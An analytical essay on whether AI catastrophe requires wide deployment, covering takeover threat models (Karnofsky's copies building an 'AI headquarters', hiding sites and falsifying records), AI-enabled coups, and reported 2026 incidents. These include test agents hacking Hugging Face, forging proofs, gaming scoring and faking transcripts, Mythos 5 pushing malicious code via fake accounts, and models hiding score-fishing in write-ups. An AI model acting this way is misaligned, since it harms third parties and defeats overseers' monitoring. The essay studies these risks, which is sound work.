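Davidson distinguishes two meanings of the speed of AI "takeoff". Capabilities takeoff is how quickly AI's abilities improve as they approach and pass the human level. Impact takeoff is how quickly AI's effects on some part of the world grow. His three-year guess was about capabilities. If the AI was aligned, he expected its use to grow more slowly, taking about ten years to go from 20 per cent to more than 95 per cent of economic tasks. He thought workers would resist it, organisations would adapt slowly, and people would be cautious about letting AI make important decisions.

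If the AI is not aligned, he expects the opposite. Human decisions about deployment would limit its impact until AI systems realised that together they could disempower humanity, and then its impact would rise suddenly. In his extreme case, regulation prevents almost any economic effect until that moment. Yudkowsky makes a similar prediction but explains it differently.

Davidson gives about a 15 per cent chance that AI will be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy when it first becomes able to disempower humanity, though he calls this figure especially uncertain. So he thinks AI will probably have a large economic effect first, which seems similar to Christiano's view.

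But $3 trillion could be hard to see in world growth. It is about 3 per cent of a $100 trillion economy, so if AI took five years to add it, annual growth would rise only from 3 to 3.6 per cent. That is far below the 5 per cent that Davidson treats as a sign that something extraordinary is happening. AI could therefore pass his $3 trillion mark and then become dangerous while world growth still looked ordinary. Watching AI companies' sales would give much more warning than watching world output.

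### Revenue and output in 2025 and 2026

Kokotajlo thought the market value of leading AI companies would be a much better guide than output, and sales are now large enough to track too. You and Bye (2026) report in *An update on AI's most important number* that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from a yearly rate of $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. They calculate, "very naively", that if revenue kept tripling every year, it would match today's world economy in about six years.

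Revenue growth may already be slowing at OpenAI. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put the company's annualized revenue at $50 billion in October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that this figure had not risen in two months and that the company's quarterly performance was nearly 20 per cent below its own projections. Two flat months at one company are weak evidence about the industry, particularly when Anthropic has been taking the lead.

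World output shows nothing similar. The International Monetary Fund expected growth to fall from 3.5 per cent in 2025 to 3.1 per cent in 2026, then rise to 3.4 per cent in 2027 (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). An oil shock held growth down, and the Fund's economists thought the AI boom was offsetting some of the damage.

American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, which *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) links partly to investment in AI. The average since 1947 is 3.1 per cent, according to Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), but quarterly growth varies widely, and fell from 4 per cent in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.2 per cent in the fourth. Econbrowser adds that much of the AI spending went on imported goods, so its net contribution to American output was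 modest. Building data centres also raises output whether or not the AI inside them ever does useful work, so a construction boom is not the growth Christiano has in mind, which comes from AI doing the work.

AI sales are rising fast while economic growth remains ordinary. We would expect this from Davidson's distinction between capability and impact, since capability can run years ahead of impact. It also fits one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, in which weaker AI becomes very profitable and alarms everyone, but the point of no return still comes before growth rises. However, we would also see this pattern in the early years if Christiano is right, and until the end if Yudkowsky is right. The sales figures do count against the inference Kokotajlo's colleagues drew in 2020 from AI's lack of major economic uses, because AI now has such uses.

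The whole generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year, according to an estimate cited by You and Bye. If it tripled every year, it would reach Davidson's $3 trillion mark in about two and a half years, around early 2029. The value AI adds may be larger than its revenue. If AI is still unable to disempower humanity by then, Davidson's 15 per cent possibility will probably not come true.

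Christiano's test is harder to pass if powerful AI arrives soon. Suppose that AI capable of doubling world output in a year arrives at the start of 2030. A four-year doubling completed by then would have to run from 2026 through 2029. If the Fund's forecasts for 2026 and 2027 are right, output would have to grow by about 37 per cent in 2028 and again in 2029. Anyone who expects such powerful AI by 2030 but doubts that output will grow that fast cannot count on faster economic growth as a warning.

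## How small a deployment could be enough

A catastrophe that came before economic growth sped up would have to start while people were still making little use of AI. A developer could fill its own computers with copies of one model or use AI only to build better AI, or a few people in a company or government could use AI to seize power. Each would require some deployment, but probably too little to show up in a survey of firms.

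### An army of copies

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, that AI no more intelligent than people could defeat them if enough copies were running. Training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so a company that has just trained a human-level model already has enough chips to run a huge number of copies, even if it has no customers.

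Karnofsky counts computation in operations, meaning single steps of arithmetic. He supposes that in about 2036 somebody trains a model that can do whatever a person can do when working remotely from a computer. Training takes 10^30 operations, and each copy then uses 10^14 a second, so the same amount of computation could run the model for

10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years

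That is enough for 300 million copies to work for a year each, over 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces and their reserves. Karnofsky adds that the copies could earn money to rent more chips and find ways to run more copies on each chip.

Karnofsky based his figures on a forecasting report by Ajeya Cotra, but he assumed ten times as much training computation as she expected to be available in 2036 and a tenth of her figure for running a copy. Her central figures for that year would give about 3 million copies. Karnofsky says in a footnote that her central estimates would strengthen his point but put human-level AI further in the future. If training takes more computation than he assumed, the developer will need more chips and can then run more copies.

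### The same calculation at 2026 prices

One can repeat the calculation for 2026 in dollars. If a developer has a budget of B dollars, and an AI agent costs c dollars an hour to run, then

agents working day and night for a year = B / (8,760 × c)

because a year has 8,760 hours.

Two companies have published figures that allow a rough estimate of c. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a team of Claude agents that spent a total of 800 hours on a safety problem and used about $18,000 of computing power, or $22.50 an hour. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in August the top tenth of the company's researchers each used more than $7,000 of AI a day, at the prices customers pay, and the median researcher used more than $600, so the average was at least $940. Agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days, or about 25 hours, for each one that a person worked, so an agent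 cost at least $38 an hour.

Suppose B is $1 billion, the most that Cotra's report assumed anyone would spend on a single training run in 2025. That would pay for about 5,000 agents at Anthropic's cost and at most 3,000 at OpenAI's prices.

These numbers are at least about 60,000 times smaller than Karnofsky's, mainly because he imagined a far larger training run. At 2021 prices, the 10^30 operations in that run would have cost about $10 trillion, so his result depends on computation becoming much cheaper before human-level AI arrives. Even if a training budget of $100 billion, which Cotra expected by 2040, were spent on running 300 million copies for a year, each copy would have to cost less than four cents an hour.

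A developer could also run agents on the chips that serve its customers. OpenAI's sales were running at about $50 billion a year in late 2026, which would pay for up to 150,000 agents at $38 an hour. But customers pay for those chips, so OpenAI could run that many agents only after widely selling the model or an earlier one.

A few thousand agents would be a very large research staff, though they could not outnumber humanity. They also finish many tasks several times faster than people do. But the agents of 2026 fall well short of the human-level workers in Karnofsky's argument and often need help.

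### From a data centre to power over people

Karnofsky expects the copies to need somewhere to work without interruption, which he calls an "AI headquarters". They might persuade, bribe or threaten people into renting property and servers for them. Or they might break into their developer's computers and create false records to make it look as if they were doing the company's work. From their headquarters they could earn money, recruit more people, develop weapons and break into other computer systems.

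Most of Karnofsky's scenarios assume that people have already deployed AI widely, perhaps in military drones. He considers this likely, but his argument doesn't require it. He thinks that limiting human-level AI to a tiny share of the world's chips might be more dangerous, because a single escaped AI would have few competitors for the rest. He describes this with an image from the researcher Carl Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". His argument therefore needs only one running copy that is skilled at hacking and can reach the internet, and a developer could provide both the skill and the access in a test.

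Running costs would slow such an escape. At $22.50 an hour, running one agent day and night costs about $197,000 a year, so an escaped AI would have to earn or steal that much every year for each copy it made. Stolen computing time would be free, but somebody would eventually notice the missing capacity or the electricity bill.

AIs would also be vulnerable because of where their chips are. The chips that run the best models are in large buildings at known locations, each in some country's territory. The government there could cut off the power, freeze the bank accounts of anyone helping the AI, or send soldiers. Karnofsky accepts that people could shut down a few large sites, so he thinks the AIs would hide theirs or spread out. Their human helpers would be the legal owners, so the authorities might not realise what was there. Governments could also increase the danger by moving their AI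 research to fortified sites with their own power stations and a small, isolated staff, which they might do if they feared that rivals would bomb or sabotage it. An AI that took over such a site could use it as its headquarters.

If a government did attack, the AIs would need armed force or a threat strong enough to deter it. Karnofsky points out that many small countries are safe because an attacker would lose too much. But those countries have armies, and usually allies. Developing new weapons takes years even for rich governments. The F-35 fighter took about 15 years to go from first design to large-scale production, much of it spent on testing and on building factories. AI could speed up the design but would still have to wait for materials and test results.

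This objection is weaker if the AIs use weapons that already exist. An AI that could take control of a country's drones would not have to design any. But for that to be possible, the armed forces must already have deployed drones that software can control, which is the sort of deployment that the weaker form of the deployment view refers to.

Karnofsky also assumes that the copies would cooperate with one another against people, but says little about why. Copies of one model would presumably have similar aims, and he thinks models from different companies might too if they were trained similarly. The premise most open to doubt, however, is that the copies could turn research and money into physical force before anyone stopped them, since even 300 million copies would not help much if soldiers arrived in the first week.

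### AI that works only on AI

A developer could also keep a model in-house and use it only for AI research. This could create a feedback loop in which automated researchers make AI software more efficient, which lets the company run more or better automated researchers on the same chips, and these find the next improvement sooner. Fortune (2026) reports that many safety experts fear this loop because nobody knows whether alignment work would keep up.

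Whether the loop speeds up depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Suppose software efficiency doubles in the first 12 months, which doubles the number of AI researchers. If the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much work, twice as many researchers will finish it in 9 months, and the one after that in under 7. If this continued, there would be no limit to the number of doublings within four years. But if each doubling takes three times as much work as the last, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so the loop slows down.

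Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* puts the chance of runaway progress of the first kind at about even if research requires only researchers' effort. But AI research also requires experiments, which need chips. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Epoch AI knows of no good estimate of it for AI research, but cites an estimate of 0.7 for labour and machinery in American manufacturing. The table shows how much the elasticity matters, assuming that the stock of chips is fixed and that researchers and chips start out equally important.

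| Size of research workforce | Speed of research, elasticity 0.7 | Speed of research, elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 2.4 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 times today's | 3.7 times | 10 times |
| 1,000 times today's | 4.5 times | 32 times |
| Unlimited | 5 times | Unlimited |

With an elasticity of 0.7, even an unlimited number of AI researchers could make research only five times as fast. To speed it up more, the company would need more chips. Cotra said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a podcast and careers organisation, that improving software is only one of the loops by which AI could produce more AI. Others run through chip factories and the machines and raw materials that supply them. AI could not speed those up without being deployed there, so the software loop is the only one that a company could complete in private.

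### Evidence on the speed of the loop

By the companies' own figures, AI now does a large part of the work. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Last summer, OpenAI's agents worked more hours than its human research staff for the first time. OpenAI says it has built an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

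Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research, though AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI was writing most of Google's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

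These findings are compatible. If writing code takes 40 per cent of the time on a project, an AI that writes it instantly saves at most that 40 per cent, and checking the code may reduce the saving.

A few weeks later, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, a much lower standard than AI doing this work alone. AI could also have been helping more by the time he spoke. The October finding is better evidence about speed because it came from an assessment of the whole research process, while Kavukcuoglu was speaking in an interview.

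*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI of whether a model could make a discovery by itself. Epoch AI chose a training method that people had recently invented, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. It asked two models that had never seen the method, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent one that would do as well. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access.

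GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques, while Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5's notes describe the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Fable 5 barely mentioned this in its write-up, and Sol left it out of its own. Newer models that had probably read about the human method during training did better but still did not match its results.

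This is one test based on one discovery, and it sets a high bar. The human method was worth publishing because it worked, and other researchers presumably spent as much on ideas that failed. A fairer test would give human teams the same budget and count how many succeeded. The misleading write-ups may matter more for the feedback loop, because people have to check any research they can't trust, and the loop can then run only as fast as they can check it.

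Models do far better when somebody else has defined success. In the Anthropic experiment that cost $18,000, agents looked for ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 per cent. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Anthropic says that large gaps remain in Claude's judgment about which goals to pursue. OpenAI's agents show a similar weakness. Among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of those the agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention.

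By late 2026, AI had sped up many steps of AI research, but there was no good evidence that it could do the research without people. Anthropic argues that it may not have to. Most progress, it says, comes from trying things, seeing what breaks and fixing it, so a few people who choose the direction could oversee far more research than before.

### Practice outside the data centre

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that even automating all of a company's AI research would not produce superintelligence in every field. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once people aim at it. He thinks an AI that improved itself in isolation would keep getting better at its own tests without becoming much better at anything else.

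Reed starts from the claim that AI becomes good at what it can practise. Programming suits AI because the text of a program is the work itself, and an enormous amount of code is online. For most other work, the available text only describes what people did. Training a model on those descriptions is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. "There is no Github for closing a Series B", he writes, contrasting a website where programmers share code with the private process of raising money from investors.

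The usual answer is that more advanced AI will need fewer examples or will create its own. Reed replies that learning efficiently from data does not help if the data do not exist. Simulations could not replace the missing data, because their makers would already need to know how customers, voters or enemies would react. AI would learn these things only if it were deployed and customers shared the results with the developer.

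If Reed is right, the deployment view gains a new argument, because AI cannot become so capable in the first place without wide deployment.

Reed's argument is least convincing for the skills a hostile AI would most need. A company can copy software onto its own computers and let a model try to hack it millions of times, and the model learns at once whether each attack worked. AI research offers similar feedback, though experiments take longer. The argument fits persuasion and military strategy much better, so an AI might be excellent at hacking but poor at politics when it is first deployed.

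An AI might also learn quickly once it was out in the world. Ou, in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, reports that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten games of a complex board game. Reed uses a board game to make the opposite point, since his careful plans for a 12-hour game of Twilight Imperium collapse soon after it starts. Ten games is very little practice, but a board game has clear rules and a definite result. A player who loses can also start again, whereas an AI that tried to seize power and failed might not get a second attempt.

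Epoch AI gives a different reason to expect wide deployment first. American employers spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for research and development, and Epoch AI estimates that formal research has produced only about a fifth of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988. Most of the money from AI should therefore come from automating ordinary jobs. Automating research is also harder than it looks. Epoch AI judged that pure reasoning was enough for only six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do. By the time AI could do the other eight, it should be able to do most other jobs too, and the public would have seen several waves of automation.

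This is a good argument about profits, but a company may automate AI research first to stay ahead of its rivals, even if most of the profit is elsewhere. Medical science is also a poor guide to AI research, which people do almost entirely on computers. Epoch AI calls a runaway loop in software unlikely, but says its evidence is too weak to rule one out.

This loop needs, at a minimum, only internal use by one company's research staff. Its most doubtful premise is that more thinking can make up for a shortage of chips and real-world practice. Even if it can, the result is only a more capable model on the same computers, and that model would still need a way to gain power.

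### A few people with a large AI workforce

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, points out that seizing a country has always required many people to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire and officials can refuse to carry out orders, so even a dictator has to keep enough of them loyal. If AI could do the work of these soldiers and officials, a very small group could take and hold power without them.

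Davidson and colleagues describe several ways this might happen. A head of state could order that military AI be loyal to them alone instead of to the law. Someone at an AI company could train a secret loyalty into a model that the government later buys for its army. Or a few executives or officials could keep the best AI to themselves and use it to plan, hack, persuade and design weapons better than anyone else could.

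The routes that depend on loyal military AI require the armed forces to have deployed it, but they don't require offices and factories to have deployed AI. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI would not have to replace the whole army, because some past coups succeeded with only a few battalions while the rest of the army stayed out. If they are right, these routes count against only the stronger form of the deployment view.

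Exclusive access to powerful AI requires much less deployment. $10 million pays for about 50 agents working day and night for a year at $22.50 an hour each. A senior executive could perhaps hide that sum in a large company's research budget. Governments also use AI in small, secretive groups. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* mentions a report that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers inside the National Security Agency, an American intelligence service, to work on offensive cyber operations. This shows that a handful of people can bring advanced AI into a powerful agency, though it isn't evidence of a plot.

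The comparison with past coups has a weakness. A few battalions can succeed because other officers do nothing, either because they expect the coup to win or because they accept its leader as a plausible ruler. Officers might stand aside for a president or a general, but they have much less reason to do so for the head of a software company whose 50 agents command no troops. Plotters with exclusive access to AI would still have to win over soldiers or take control of their weapons. They might also lose their advantage quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI had closely matched public models in 2026, so a plotter at one company could face defenders using the other's model.

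Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train their models to refuse to help with a coup. Refusal would stop an ordinary employee, but someone who controls the training or steals the weights could remove it.

Most coups are not catastrophes, because most dictators eventually die or lose their supporters. A ruler whose soldiers and officials were AI might never lose them, and could arrange for them to obey a chosen successor. The plotters would then need only a little AI to begin the coup, and the lasting loss of control would come from deploying AI throughout the government afterward.

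### Internal use without a plot

Internal use could be dangerous even if nobody at the company intended harm. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, written by Stix and colleagues for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, describes two ways this could happen. In the first, a model with unintended aims does the company's AI research. It could hide those aims, weaken the checks on its own work and pass the aims on to its successors, while each generation became harder for people to understand. In the second, the model does as it is told, but automated research gives the company so large a lead that, before anybody outside knows, it gains more power than a government can restrain.

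Reed thinks this report, among others, may have the wrong focus. If AI needs real customers to become dangerous, officials who watch for internal use will be looking in the wrong place. Google also found no significant speed-up, which suggests that no such lead was building there in October 2026. Neither objection rules out the danger from a model with unintended aims, which requires a model good enough to deceive the people who check its work, not a sudden jump in ability.

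OpenAI had a warning of this kind in July 2026, when it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the computing service it used for training, and says it paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. A company can therefore interrupt its internal use of AI when it knows something is wrong. But OpenAI concedes that more capable systems can become harder to monitor.

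The argument about a secret lead is weaker. A company that wants to become richer than its rivals has to sell something, and customers would notice a product far better than any other. The company would also need many more chips and much more electricity, which are hard to hide. Secrecy could last longer if the company used AI to trade on financial markets or worked for a single government, since neither requires a public product. Anthropic and OpenAI published detailed accounts of their automated research in 2026, but they chose which figures to release.

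## Harm in 2026 from AI that was under test or unreleased

Some AI did harm in 2026 before its developer sold it, though on a far smaller scale than Karnofsky or Stix and colleagues feared. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers. The same month, during a British government test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they had found weaknesses in the internet's cryptography while testing unreleased models. All three events began in testing, the second of the five stages between storage and use across the economy.

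### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. In early July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve data as proof. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what some of these agents did next. The three investigators, working for METR, spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

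About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to put into production. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, but OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks.

OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. But they all downloaded software through the same internal service, and some found that they could leave messages there. Many agents had impossible tasks, since ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of its programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, many about ways to cheat.

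On 10 July one agent found working login details for Hugging Face left exposed on the internet. By the next afternoon agents were running their own code on the company's servers and moving deeper into its systems. About 700 took part, although they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They seem mainly to have been looking for clues about how OpenAI's software scored the test.

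Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to forge the proof that each task required. But they expected the scoring software to check their transcripts for how they had got the proof, and they were trying to fool that check. OpenAI had never set it up, so the forgeries would apparently have passed.

The agents broke into a company that had no part in the test, and into a computing environment that an unrelated customer had rented from another firm. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running, including all the main coordinators of the attack, and the investigators don't know why. Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July. OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

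These agents cooperated readily, as Karnofsky had assumed copies of a model would. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and others, to get results that would help the group, ran experiments likely to ruin their own scores. However, OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some situations, according to one of its researchers, and these agents were all trying to pass the same test. The incident shows that copies with a common goal can organise themselves against their developer's instructions. It is much weaker evidence that copies would cooperate to seize power, which none of these agents seems to have tried to do.

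In Karnofsky's scenario, AIs also take over their developer's computers and create false records to hide the takeover. The July agents did both to a small extent. At least 96 of the transcripts contain falsified entries, all of them small and obvious tests of the technique. By 19 July, agents had administrator permissions on a group of OpenAI's machines, part of the compromise that led the company to interrupt its training. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, agents discussed tampering with transcripts to deceive the scoring software, not people. But controlling AI by monitoring it requires accurate records, whatever the reason for falsifying them.

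The investigators could not read all the transcripts themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found it prone to errors and too charitable to the agents, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them.

### A British test with internet access

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models for dangerous abilities. In late July it asked several models to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. One of them, Mythos 5, had already been released to invited partners for defensive security work, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

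UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the most serious result of a test of Mythos 5. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI says no real-world harm resulted. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did at the time, and the test ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models.

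Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* quotes AISI as finding unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, about one in five. The other models therefore did so in one of their 79 runs.

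One possible excuse is that Mythos 5 thought everything was part of the simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined this by replaying the scenario in a simulated copy. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were not real people. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar but less marked results. A model's stated belief that it is in a test is therefore a poor reason to dismiss its behaviour in that test.

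Newer Claude models attacked less often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause is better training or the newer models recognising tests more often. If the cause is test recognition, these models might behave worse in real work than in the replays.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. UK AISI later tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, this time with another AI simulating everything outside the model. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (UK AISI, 2026)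 reports that GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than earlier OpenAI models.

| Model under test | Access the testers intended | What the model could reach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | A software-download service, with no contact between agents | Other agents and the internet | Break-in at Hugging Face |
| Mythos 5 | The internet | The internet | Failed attempt on a real software project |
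| Claude models in four tests | A simulation only | The internet | Unauthorised access to real systems |
| GPT-6 Astra | A simulation only | A simulation only | Attacks on simulated targets |

In several of these cases, models went beyond their instructions or the test's intended scope, but they affected real people and companies only when the models could reach them. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power. GPT-6 Astra was the most capable publicly named model in the table, but it harmed nobody because AISI had given it no power outside the simulation.

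The table fits less well with their expectation that controlling AI will not be particularly hard. In the first and third rows, the testers meant to withhold access and failed. They were also sometimes slow to notice. One of the four Claude incidents happened in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August, after an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity.

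### Weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography keeps data private and lets computers check who sent a message. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed, and a model can find such flaws without access to anyone's computers.

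The two companies say the findings do not immediately threaten the public. They reported the findings to the US government, restricted access to them, and have not named the algorithms or published their methods. They also brought forward their own move to "post-quantum" cryptography, which relies on different mathematics and can resist quantum computers. They now plan to finish the move in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now.

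The discovery also led the National Security Agency (NSA), which sets security rules for sensitive government networks, to urge a faster move to the new standards. It did so on 2 December, before the public knew who had made the discovery. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) points to a tension between that day's official statements. In its own statement, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat", but in a joint statement, it and two other agencies found no immediate and widespread threat. Both could be true if the danger is confined to a few sensitive systems or will take time to arrive.

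Bitcoin's price fell sharply, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (December 2026). After the joint statement it rose by about 3 per cent, from $43,300 to nearly $44,700, but lost the gain within hours. Bitcoin relies on elliptic-curve cryptography, and the companies have not said whether their findings affect it, so investors may have lost money because of a weakness that Bitcoin does not have.

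The models were still under test when they found the weaknesses, but governments and companies changed their plans because of the results. By then people were relying on an unreleased model's work, which is use in the ordinary sense. The use was very small, since a few researchers and officials could act on the discovery without any firm adopting the model.

A discovery is harder to contain than a model, because a stolen model still needs chips to run, while someone who learns how to exploit a mathematical weakness might not need AI at all. Keeping the method secret also works only until somebody else finds it. Two companies found it separately within months, which suggests that a third could, and Anthropic and OpenAI point out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing this research.

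The world had already started replacing older cryptography because of quantum computers. In July the cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), wrote that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, provided it does not undermine all the hard problems on which cryptography rests. He was responding to work in which Anthropic's researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to find better attacks on two algorithms. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) says that neither attack affected any system in use. But one of them greatly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method, so newer cryptography is not automatically safe from AI. The December findings, a little over four months later, leave the official American post-quantum standards intact but do concern cryptography in current use.

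### Why the harm stayed small

These events did little damage, and what they imply about more capable AI depends on why. If people's precautions contained the models, better precautions could contain stronger ones, but if the models weren't capable of doing more damage, the next models might be.

In its August risk report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic also judges in its *Risk Report* (2026) that the kinds of misalignment it knows about, or that appear only in certain situations, are less likely to cause a catastrophe through customers' use than through its own. So Anthropic does not assume that the danger begins at release. At the time, it was using its most capable model only internally.

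METR examined the rating in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if it existed. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

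Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. The review's conclusion still fits the events of July, when people outside the test twice helped to stop a model that the testers had failed to contain. A software maintainer turned down the malicious code, and Hugging Face shut the intruders out.

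Safety that depends on limited capability also weakens as models improve. The risk report covers models as of 15 July, and METR published its review on 20 October. At METR's rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, the time horizons of leading models would have grown by more than 80 per cent between those dates.

In June, METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate leading AI research projects lasting several weeks, but METR's hardest tasks were too easy to show the upper limit of what the model could do. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed little catastrophic risk from automated research, but added that they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for it.

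Cotra, who helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack, takes the more alarmed view. Writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence, she called it "a major warning shot" that might be the last. Hundreds of agents ignored their instructions, got out of their test and attacked a third party for a test score. More capable agents that behaved the same way could do far more damage.

Someone who holds the deployment view can accept all of this and still deny that it is evidence against that view. OpenAI ran the agents on a network from which they could reach the internet, and AISI deliberately connected Mythos 5 to the internet. Both were uses of AI, even though they were tests, and ordinary security measures could have prevented the harm. Nobody died, and people regained control within days. The agents did not come close to taking over a power grid or an army, and none of the events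 involved automating the economy.

This defence holds for the claim that catastrophe requires wide deployment, because there was no catastrophe, but not for the claim that AI is harmless until customers can buy it. Nearly all the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that was not for sale. The events also show that a small amount of AI use can cause some harm. Running 700 agents at $22.50 an hour each, the cost of Anthropic's research agents, would cost about $16,000 an hour, which is too little for any survey of AI's use in the economy to detect.

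AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default, and it is adding real-time monitoring and finer control over what a model can reach. If it had taken these precautions before July, Mythos 5 would probably not have reached the maintainer. They would not have prevented the cryptographic discoveries, which a model could have made on a computer with no network connection.

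## Loss of human influence through dependence on AI

People might lose control of their future because they gave AI most of the work and it did the work well. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen without a sudden jump in capability or a plot among AI systems. Better security around tests would not prevent such a catastrophe, because the AI would never break a rule. Of all the proposed routes to catastrophe, this one depends most on wide deployment.

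### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, governments and cultures mostly give people what they want, though far from perfectly. This is partly because people steer institutions on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people to work, pay taxes, fight and obey, so they can't treat people too badly for long. Kulveit and colleagues think this need protects people more than deliberate steering does. It is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

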